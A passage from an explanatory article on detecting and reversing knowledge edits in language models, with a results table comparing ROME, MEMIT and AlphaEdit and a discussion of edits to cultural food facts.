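| ROME | 100 | 28 | 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 21 | 59 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 26 | 50 | 57 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 21 | 55 | 44 |

The method works fairly well on ROME edits. When it was tested on MEMIT, the editing technique that most commonsense editing builds on, it lost almost half of the edits it was supposed to keep, even when the model contained only 100 edits. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the model's answers matched the original model's for only 5% of the chosen facts when the researchers used the exact wording of the edits. Jiang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT's edits become entangled because it spreads them over several layers.

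Using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back is simpler and did at least as well as the new method in this part of the test. About the same share of the 50 returned to the original answer after 100 edits, and the model kept 77% to 91% of the others. On a second set of facts, the new method often preserved more.

All these experiments concern facts with short answers. Nobody has tested whether detection or reversal works on customs, or whether either reduces the harm to a cultural group.

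A developer who keeps the original weights and a log of edits hardly needs these methods. The developer can leave out the rice edit and apply the others to a fresh copy of the model, which takes minutes with the fastest editing tools. If the edit is memory-based, deleting the stored entry is enough. The developer would still have to decide what to do next, because undoing the edit restores the answer about bread, which suits users in Tbilisi but is the one users in Manila complained about.
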